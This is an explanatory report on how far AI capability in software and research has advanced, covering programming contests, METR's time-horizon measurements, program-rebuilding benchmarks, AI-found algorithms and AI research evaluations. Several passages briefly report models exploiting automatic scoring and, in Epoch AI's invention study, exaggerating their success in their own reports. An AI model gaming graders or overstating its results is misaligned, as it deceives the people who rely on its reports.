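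No finalist solved Problem C, but it was one of the three problems that the system solved quickly. The system took about three hours to solve Problem D, which at least one finalist solved. A problem's difficulty for people is therefore only a rough guide to its difficulty for a model.

If the system had stopped after two hours, problems D and E would have looked beyond its reach. Dębiak observed that AI had moved past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was helpless. The Decoder reports that the system had no internet access and combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program for using more inference compute. Minaiev said that the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. If so, better models contributed to the win along with long hours of computation.

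### How an agent won a heuristic contest

The Japanese company Sakana AI reports that its ALE-Agent finished first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest in December 2025, ahead of 804 human participants. Contestants had to plan how to produce apples with machines, which were themselves built by other machines, and so on. The company is reporting its own result, but AtCoder publishes the standings.

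The agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which cost about $1,300 in total. It generated many programs at once, summarized what had worked and used the summaries to write the next versions. The winning program first built a plan by repeatedly taking the most promising next step, assigning value to machines even if they were not yet running. It then improved the plan by *simulated annealing*, a standard technique that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Some of the changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which the problem's author had not anticipated.

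That author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected language models to struggle because the first stage seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading the logs, Nochide said that this insight did not appear in them and that people were still better at the first stage. The agent had won by combining a huge number of trials with reasoning. This is an unusually clear case of a system finding a new solution without the kind of understanding that experts thought necessary.

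However, one win is weak evidence of general superiority. Sakana AI calculates that ALE-Agent's results over all its contests would rank it only 66th among active users. Results also vary widely from problem to problem. *ALE-Bench* (2025) scores models on 40 past AtCoder heuristic problems, using a scale like a contest rating. o4-mini-high scored 2,545 on one problem and 791 on another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −70 and 2,446 on the same two problems.

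### The 2026 olympiad

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August, after OpenAI's AtCoder wins. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the olympiad's problems. The winner among nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues ran the system before the problems became public, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The olympiad's organizers did not supervise the run, so the score is unofficial.

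Ficek and colleagues analyzed how the parts of their system contribute to such scores. They tested two general versions, Nano-CC with 30 billion parameters and Ultra-CC with 550 billion, on the 2025 problems, where a gold medal required 438.3 points.

| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After training on another model's solutions | 280 | 304 |
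| After reinforcement learning | 291 | – |
| First round of 10 submissions per problem | 361 | 344 |
| Fifth round, 50 submissions per problem | 468 | 502 |

In each round, the system generated up to 200 programs, submitted ten that behaved differently from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. Hand-built strategies therefore still improved these models' results a lot, even though o3 had not needed one on the 2024 problems. The larger model gained more from the five rounds, just as the larger AlphaCode models gained more from extra samples.

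Feedback from the grader was not the only cause of these gains. Ficek and colleagues also graded 200 independent programs per problem and kept the best result on each subtask, which gave Nano-CC a score of 461 and Ultra-CC a score of 505. The feedback strategy's main achievement was to reach about the same scores within the limit of 50 submissions.

### What the wins cost

Contest rules limit time and submissions, but not computing power. OpenAI has not said how much computing power its AtCoder system used, so its wins are evidence against a ceiling on ability but give little evidence about whether that ability is affordable. Sakana AI spent $1,300 on its win, which shows that winning can be cheap, at least in a short contest.

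The number of samples is a poor measure of how much computation a method uses. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem, while the NVIDIA strategy generates at most 1,000. But AlphaCode's programs had at most 768 tokens, and Nano-CC's answers in reinforcement learning had as many as 255,000, most of them reasoning. At those maximum lengths, AlphaCode would generate 768 million tokens per problem, about three times the NVIDIA strategy's 255 million.

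Very tight limits on attempts and tokens can make models look much weaker. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) gave models one attempt at each of 315 old Codeforces problems, with no tools and at most 2,048 tokens in which to write a plan, a proof and then the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 28.6% of the hard problems (those rated above 1,900), and GPT-4o solved 9.5%. The conditions were lenient in other respects, since the problems predated both models' training cutoffs and a program had to pass at most three public tests. Jha and Jha blame a fundamental failure to combine learned concepts, but scores obtained under such tight limits can't establish what the models are unable to do.

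### New problems of a familiar kind

Contest problems are new, but they belong to one of the best-documented genres in programming. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and used another model to write 1.2 million worked solutions. Training Nano-CC on these solutions more than doubled its score, whereas reinforcement learning without them raised it only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the maximum. The larger, initially stronger model gained much less from the worked solutions. OpenAI says it did not train its 2025 systems for particular contests, but their general training very probably included many contest problems.

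Human contestants practice on old problems too, and some new problems have semantic duplicates among the old ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for Codeforces. Duplicates are a less convincing explanation for problems C and E at AtCoder, because the finalists know the old problems extremely well and none of them solved C or E. Those two results are strong evidence that a system can find new combinations of known techniques, and perhaps new techniques, within a genre it has practiced heavily. They are much weaker evidence about rare genres, because nobody has 22,000 examples of those.

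A contest problem comes with a complete statement, example inputs and a grader. A request to change a bank's rounding rule may lack these. The form of the grading may also matter. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the grader reports only pass or fail, Ultra-CC rose from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that this feedback gave it less information than the IOI's subtask scores.

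Short time limits also favor machines. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most about a dozen times in four hours, while a model can make about 100 revisions. In 2025, ALE-Agent did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones. Dębiak guesses that people could match the 2026 heuristic score with a few more days of work, which suggests that the system led there partly because it was faster. However, nobody knows how long the finalists would have needed to solve problems C and E.

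## Trends in the length of software tasks that AI completes

Programming contests last a few hours or, at most, a few weeks. Many software projects take longer, so winning a contest doesn't show that a system can complete a long project. METR measures this ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons have doubled every few months, and in 2026 a model rebuilt a program, a task that would probably take an engineer weeks. But a long task can consist entirely of familiar steps, so these results are better evidence that models can complete long tasks than that they can solve rare problems.

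### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

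METR then gives the same tasks to a model working as an agent. It uses a small practice set to choose the agent's tools, runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, and scores the results automatically. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the automatic scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

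Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a larger α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time t doubles. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths, once each. The numbers are invented.

| Human time | Tasks solved | Chance on the fitted curve |
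|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 of 10 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 of 10 | 9% |

The best fit has α = 5.23 and β = 0.757, which gives a time horizon of two hours. The AI has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 34 minutes or less.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some property other than length must separate the tasks it always solves from those it never does.

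### From seven months to less than four

METR published its first estimates in March 2025. It revised them in January 2026 using more tasks (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*). It revised them again on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The November figure in the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

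| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days, or 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days, or 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Faster progress explains only part of the change between the first two rows. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 165 days since 2023. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, although METR also covered fewer models the second time. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 34 times that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 89 times on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

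METR also considered whether the trend might be the start of an S-shaped curve that will level off, but saw no slowdown that would justify fitting one. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues could estimate an upper limit for reinforcement learning only because their training runs had begun to level off. An exponential fit to time horizons therefore doesn't rule out a later ceiling, but the data don't indicate where one would be.

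### Why the newest values are the least certain

The next table gives METR's estimates from the January 2026 revision, plus a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late-2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
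| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model could do most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

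The invented example shows why a shortage of hard tasks matters. One more success on the 16-hour tasks would raise the first model's horizon from 2 hours to about 2.4. A stronger model that solved all the 15-minute and one-hour tasks, nine of the four-hour tasks and seven of the 16-hour tasks would have a fitted horizon of 29 hours, longer than any task in the test. One more success at 16 hours, a single result out of 40, would nearly double that horizon to 52 hours, an increase equal to several months of progress on METR's trend.

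Critics had noticed the shortage in METR's first set of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nothing in the range from two to four hours, which probably contained only six samples. Most of them came from capture-the-flag contests, where participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model didn't get better at other software work.

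METR responded by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal, citing The Information, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 40-hour week is within the interval for Opus 4.6, so those two values alone don't show that the horizon grew from one model to the other. The evidence for growth comes from the whole series, in which the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 40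 times the top of GPT-4's.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Two statisticians at Berkeley tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve f, shared by all the models:

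log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the models, tasks that take a person half an hour were on average hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well their curve predicted results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mainly because it was more accurate for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

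This finding weakens the evidence for a sharp acceleration. METR's faster trend starts with versions of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 came in the range of task lengths where extra minutes add little difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, the rescaled points almost matched METR's original series. METR's chart may therefore track rising ability well, even though it is misleading to label a level of ability "30 minutes".

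Difficulty may also rise unevenly with human time among tasks longer than those in the data, which go up to about 30 hours. If it rose steeply over some range, horizons would grow slowly there even if models kept improving at the same rate, and the chart would seem to show a ceiling. Over a range where difficulty barely rose, horizons would grow so quickly that the change would look like a sudden breakthrough.

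The human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to account for this. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that several people failed can look shorter than it is. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR suspects a different error that makes the horizons too long, because its testers start without the background knowledge that people doing the same work in their own jobs would have, and so take more time.

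The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense, because doubling every human time also doubles every horizon and leaves the ratios between them the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, it would have underestimated the long times more than the short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

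### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Ordinary software work often lacks all of these features. METR agrees with critics on this point and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's daily work. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project. In METR's first paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The November update also includes tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on these than on coding.

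METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. In some fields, the time a task takes humans may not be a useful measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time humans needed had little relation to whether the models succeeded.

Horizons in daily use may be far shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons for 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. Naam estimates each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133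 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's and implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Those ratios compare different things, so they don't measure METR's error. The 26.7 hours was converted from another index, and real requests can be impossible or too vague for any programmer to satisfy, an objection Naam also discusses. Naam's claim about growth matters more to whether there is a ceiling. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, benchmark horizons could keep doubling while the amount of ordinary work people can give a model rises only gradually. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give a better model harder work.

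### Rebuilding whole programs

Researchers can also test long tasks directly by giving a model an entire project. Epoch AI developed one such benchmark, *MirrorCode*, with METR and released it in June 2026. A model gets command-line access to an existing program and must write a new one that behaves identically, without access to the internet or the original source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. Some of the tests stay hidden until the model has finished, so it can't pass by storing a table of the expected outputs.

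The largest success that Epoch AI describes is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the model cost between $0.37 and $3.14 for each hour the engineer would have needed.

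One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. Opus 4.7 had the highest score at release, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could complete only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Anyone who tested those older models, or who stopped each run after $10, would have concluded that AI could not complete projects like gotree.

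Results were much worse on ProgramBench, which a team including creators of SWE-bench had released a month earlier, in May 2026. Models again have to rebuild existing programs. For each of the 200 tasks, they get an executable and its documentation, but they may not decompile the executable to recover its source code. The programs range from small tools such as jq, which extracts data from files, to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. None of the nine models tested fully completed any task.

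The two results are less contradictory than they look. SQLite and FFmpeg are much larger than gotree, and much of the work on MirrorCode went into removing programs whose behavior a model could not reasonably work out. Requiring a perfect copy is also a very strict standard for large programs. If a rebuilt program has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tests, it has only a 37% chance of passing them all. The gotree rebuild would also fail by this standard. A score of zero on ProgramBench therefore doesn't show how much of each program the models rebuilt, and it isn't good evidence of a ceiling.

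### Endurance and novelty

Both benchmarks use well-known open-source programs, and models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs that models had memorized the programs. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization doesn't seem to explain most of the results. Epoch AI can't rule out that memorization helped, but it expects the ability to carry over to programs a model has never seen.

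Rebuilding a program requires little invention, even when the model hasn't memorized the code. Someone has already decided what the program should do, and the model can run the original to learn the correct output for many inputs. The model still has to plan a structure for thousands of lines and keep its parts consistent, but most of the parts are familiar, such as reading a file, parsing a command or walking through a tree. Small gains in accuracy per step, which Sinha and colleagues studied, and better correction of mistakes could therefore make a model much better at rebuilding programs without giving it any new skill.

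METR's tasks have more variety, but the time a person needs still reflects different kinds of difficulty. A job may take 40 hours because it has hundreds of routine steps, or because it takes 39 hours to find the one idea that solves it. METR excludes the most extreme cases of routine work, so a thousand one-hour problems that many people could solve separately don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is to debug a complex system in which every repair reveals another fault. That requires persistence and adaptation, but not necessarily an idea that is new to the model.

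A rare problem can also be short. A programmer who knows a bank's COBOL system might change how it rounds interest in ten minutes, far below the time horizon of any leading model. A model without access to the bank's conventions could still fail every time. METR's measurements don't capture such failures, because METR deliberately excludes work that depends on knowing an employer's systems.

Even if such problems were in the test, they might barely affect the result. Suppose that 5% of tasks at every length require rare knowledge, and that a model always fails those. To succeed on half of all tasks, it must succeed on 52.6% of the others. On the curve from the invented example, this shortens the horizon from 40 hours to about 36. The horizon could keep doubling every four months even if models never solved any of the rare tasks.

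Researchers could look for this by comparing rare tasks with common ones of the same length. MirrorCode allows one such comparison. For its regular leaderboard, Epoch AI has models rebuild each of 15 programs in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Because the program is the same, consistently lower scores in the less common language would suggest that unfamiliarity holds the models back, though some programs may also be harder to write in Ada.

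## Unsolved problems and work without a quick check

When a model rebuilds an existing program, someone has already solved the problem, and the model can check its answers against the original. Other problems may have no known solution, no quick and easy way to check an answer, or neither. People who argue about a ceiling often conflate these two properties, although a problem can have one without the other.

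| | Quick check | No quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem | Sorting a list, with a test suite | Changing how an old banking system rounds interest, without tests |
| New problem | Proving an open conjecture in Lean | Choosing a research question worth a year of work |

Reinforcement learning needs automatic checks, so it should help most with problems that have them, whether or not those problems are new. In 2026, language models solved famous open problems that a proof can settle. Their record on work without a quick check was uneven, and studies of it seem to contradict one another.

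### Faster algorithms for two old problems

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, so a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two of the n points in a network, such as the towns on a road map. The textbook method for this takes about n³ steps. In decades of work, researchers had found slightly faster methods, but nobody had lowered either exponent.

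Many computer scientists therefore adopted the hypothesis that nobody could. They extended it to other problems through *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to turn any fast algorithm for B into a fast one for A. So if A has no fast algorithm, B can't have one either.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. For whole numbers that aren't extremely large, it lowers the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. Reductions then gave faster algorithms for many other problems, such as choosing the most valuable items that fit in a knapsack.

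The improvement has no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent by itself would save less than 2% of the steps in 3SUM, and it would halve them only if the list had about 10^376 numbers. The algorithm also has enormous fixed overhead that the exponent doesn't reflect. The result matters because it shows that n² and n³ are not the limits researchers thought they were.

### How the algorithm saves work

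Known reductions turn both problems into a matrix multiplication problem, where a matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose one matrix has N rows of D numbers and the other has N columns of D numbers. Each of the N² entries in their product comes from multiplying the matching numbers in one row and one column, then adding the results. The reductions require only about N²/√D of these entries, but those can be anywhere in the product.

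Before 2026, there were two obvious ways to get them. The comparison below assumes D = 10,000 and ignores fixed overhead and slowly growing factors.

| Method | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each needed entry separately | N²√D | 100 N² |
| Compute the whole product with fast matrix multiplication | N² | N² |
| New algorithm | N²/D^0.063 | 0.56 N² |

The new algorithm takes less time than writing down the whole product. But it requires N to be at least D^18, which is 10^72 in this example, so no computer could ever run that case.

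The saving comes from sharing. The clearest explanation is in Karingula and Lovett (2026), *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, which proves the same result with weaker exponents. Suppose an entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then for any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + p_j)(y_j + q_j) + (x₂ − p_j)y_j] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

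where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. This looks wasteful, because it uses seven multiplications where two would do. But the x's and y's cancel, so the algorithm can build them from other numbers in the matrices. It chooses them so that each of the six products in the sum also helps to compute other entries. Only the seventh product, the one it subtracts, belongs to a single entry. In Karingula and Lovett's construction, each shared product serves k entries, and their proof takes k to be at least 81.

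The algorithm applies this rule repeatedly to blocks of the matrices, halving D each time. The mathematician Arnold Schönhage published the underlying identity in 1981, and Don Coppersmith built a matrix multiplication algorithm on it in 1982. The new idea was to skip every product in Coppersmith's algorithm that no needed entry uses, and to prove that few products remain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches themselves with other identities and failed. They say the idea would not work well with most known matrix multiplication algorithms.

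### Where the discovery came from

Claude found a faster 3SUM algorithm without being asked for one. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in the theory of cryptography. One of them concerned schemes that are secure only if a certain problem about weighted networks is hard in typical cases. The model was asked to verify and improve the schemes, but instead it found a faster algorithm for the network problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It generated 16 million tokens during the session with no human input.

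Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of Claude's reductions with published ones, and derived a version that answers requests for single entries as they arrive. After they finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model verified its main results in Lean. Karingula and Lovett's simpler proof followed on October 14. They developed it with ChatGPT, Codex and a large group of AI agents that explored alternative proofs.

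### A new method for linear programming

OpenAI's November 2026 result concerns *linear programming*, a problem with far more everyday uses. It means finding the best plan when every limit can be written as a simple sum. For example, a bakery might want the most profitable mix of loaves and cakes, given its flour and oven time. Airlines and factories solve much larger versions every day.

Efficient algorithms for linear programming have existed since 1979, but their guaranteed maximum number of steps depends on how many digits the numbers have. If the bakery measures its flour to the milligram instead of the kilogram, that maximum goes up, even though the plan has the same number of products and limits. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of products and limits, and grows no faster than a fixed power of them. The mathematician Steve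 Smale included finding such an algorithm in a 1998 list of problems for the next century.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that its AI had found. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the field's two big open problems. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI's AI disproved in work released the same day, with a proof that the Lean proof checker accepted. Under the conjecture, a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. The standard simplex method moves along these edges, so the disproof means that it can't always be fast from an arbitrary starting corner, however cleverly it chooses its path.

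### What this means for the recombination argument

The 3SUM result shows that a model can solve a problem without having something close to the answer in its training data. No published algorithm had an exponent below 2, and many experts believed that none existed, so the problem was novel in the strict sense. The result refutes one version of many skeptics' claim that language models only recombine what they have seen.

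A weaker version is that models build answers from known parts. That describes the 3SUM algorithm well, since it combines an identity from 1981, a matrix method from 1982 and reductions that researchers had published to show the problem was hard. But human researchers also work this way. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had the same general approach in mind but did not find the right part to use with it. Building from known parts implies a ceiling only if some solutions can't be built that way, or if there are too many possible combinations to search.

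The two refuted hypotheses appear to have been weaker than others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that researchers had long known fast ways to solve 3SUM and shortest paths in theoretical models of computing that are more powerful than ordinary computers. Researchers know of no such method for CNF-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true, and the hypothesis that CNF-SAT is hard still stands. The new technique doesn't even speed up 3SUM when it uses four numbers instead of three. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can find a decisive combination of existing ideas that experts missed, but much weaker evidence that it can produce a kind of idea unlike any existing one.

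### Successes without a count of failures

The published successes don't show how often models succeed. If one company's model solves five of ten famous problems and another's solves five of 5,000, both companies can announce five breakthroughs, but their success rates are 50% and 0.1%.

The account of the 3SUM discovery gives the length of the successful session but not how many other problems the employee tried or how many sessions failed. The session's 16 million tokens is small compared with the 255 million that NVIDIA's strategy for the informatics olympiad could use on one contest problem. But if Anthropic ran a thousand similar sessions for each success, the total would be 16 billion tokens. OpenAI's total effort on the linear programming result is similarly unclear.

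Counting results can also overstate how often a model has a good idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list dozens of problems that now have faster algorithms, but nearly all of these improvements come from one discovery combined with known reductions, so they count as one success.

These gaps matter more for forecasting cost and reliability than for deciding whether current methods can solve a novel problem at all, because one valid proof is enough to show that they can.

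### Inventing a training method

AI research is a harder test, because a promising idea may fail for reasons that only an experiment can reveal. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a way of training AI. The test measured their attempts against a recent method devised by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

The models could run experiments worth thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score by 20 points, the models would have raised it by 3 points and 0.4 points. Both models also exaggerated their success in their reports. Two newer models came closer to the human method's gain but didn't match it. They already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent one like it.

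The human method was also chosen as a benchmark because it succeeded. Most researchers who try to invent a training method probably fail too, so the 15% compares a model's single project with one of the field's better results. It is still a poor result for a system that is supposed to replace the field's researchers.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished, so no model could have read them. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. With only two questions, an agent that satisfied such judges half the time would still fail both in one out of four such studies.

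### Choosing the next experiment

A third study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. It tested whether models can choose informative experiments, an ability researchers call *research taste*. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, which separated the model's judgment from its programming skill.

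One goal described in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) is working out how best to fine-tune a model for a particular job. A model with better taste needs less computing power to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would have needed about 43 hours of computing where the best expert would have used 100.

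The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the leading models in December 2025 were only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, so a test a year earlier would have supported the opposite conclusion.

### Work that people grade by hand

Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own projects. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

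Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are nearly equal on the index that Epoch AI calculates from standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks therefore omit something that matters in this work, or the index gives it too little weight.

METR's November update included two kinds of judgment task. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to fully reconcile, but both suggest that even the best designs were at most close to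 useful.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The speed of feedback explains part of the difference. In *TasteVal*, every experiment produces a measurement that the model can use to choose the next experiment. A model that designs a test for METR gets no such measurement while it works, because only a researcher can judge whether the test is useful.

But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's models could also run experiments on their training methods and measure the gains. Their task differed in two other ways. They had to invent a method, whereas tuning a model may only require choosing well among known options. Each trial of a training method also takes computing time, while a model can work through many steps of a proof by reasoning alone. Epoch AI's invention study is therefore the best evidence among the five that novelty remains difficult even when an answer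 can eventually be measured, although the 3SUM discovery shows that this difficulty can sometimes be overcome.

Some tasks also leave the goal partly unstated. The best evidence that this matters comes from comparing one model's work on different tasks, since its general level of ability can't explain the contrast. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that none of the public models METR had previously evaluated had solved. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks.

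Kirgis and colleagues' result also fits this explanation, because the agents succeeded at the engineering but failed at the part that required judging what would count as a good answer. The failure to pick out key findings in Epoch AI's study of daily work fits it as well. Researchers could test the idea by giving some agents the graders' criteria in advance. If those agents did much better, unstated goals would be the main obstacle. If they did no better, the main obstacle would more likely be a lack of ability or feedback.

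Without an outside check, an agent has to judge its own work. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and its invention study found exaggerated reports. An agent that thinks its first draft is excellent has little reason to revise it, so more inference compute may help much less than in a programming contest, where a failed test forces the agent to try again.

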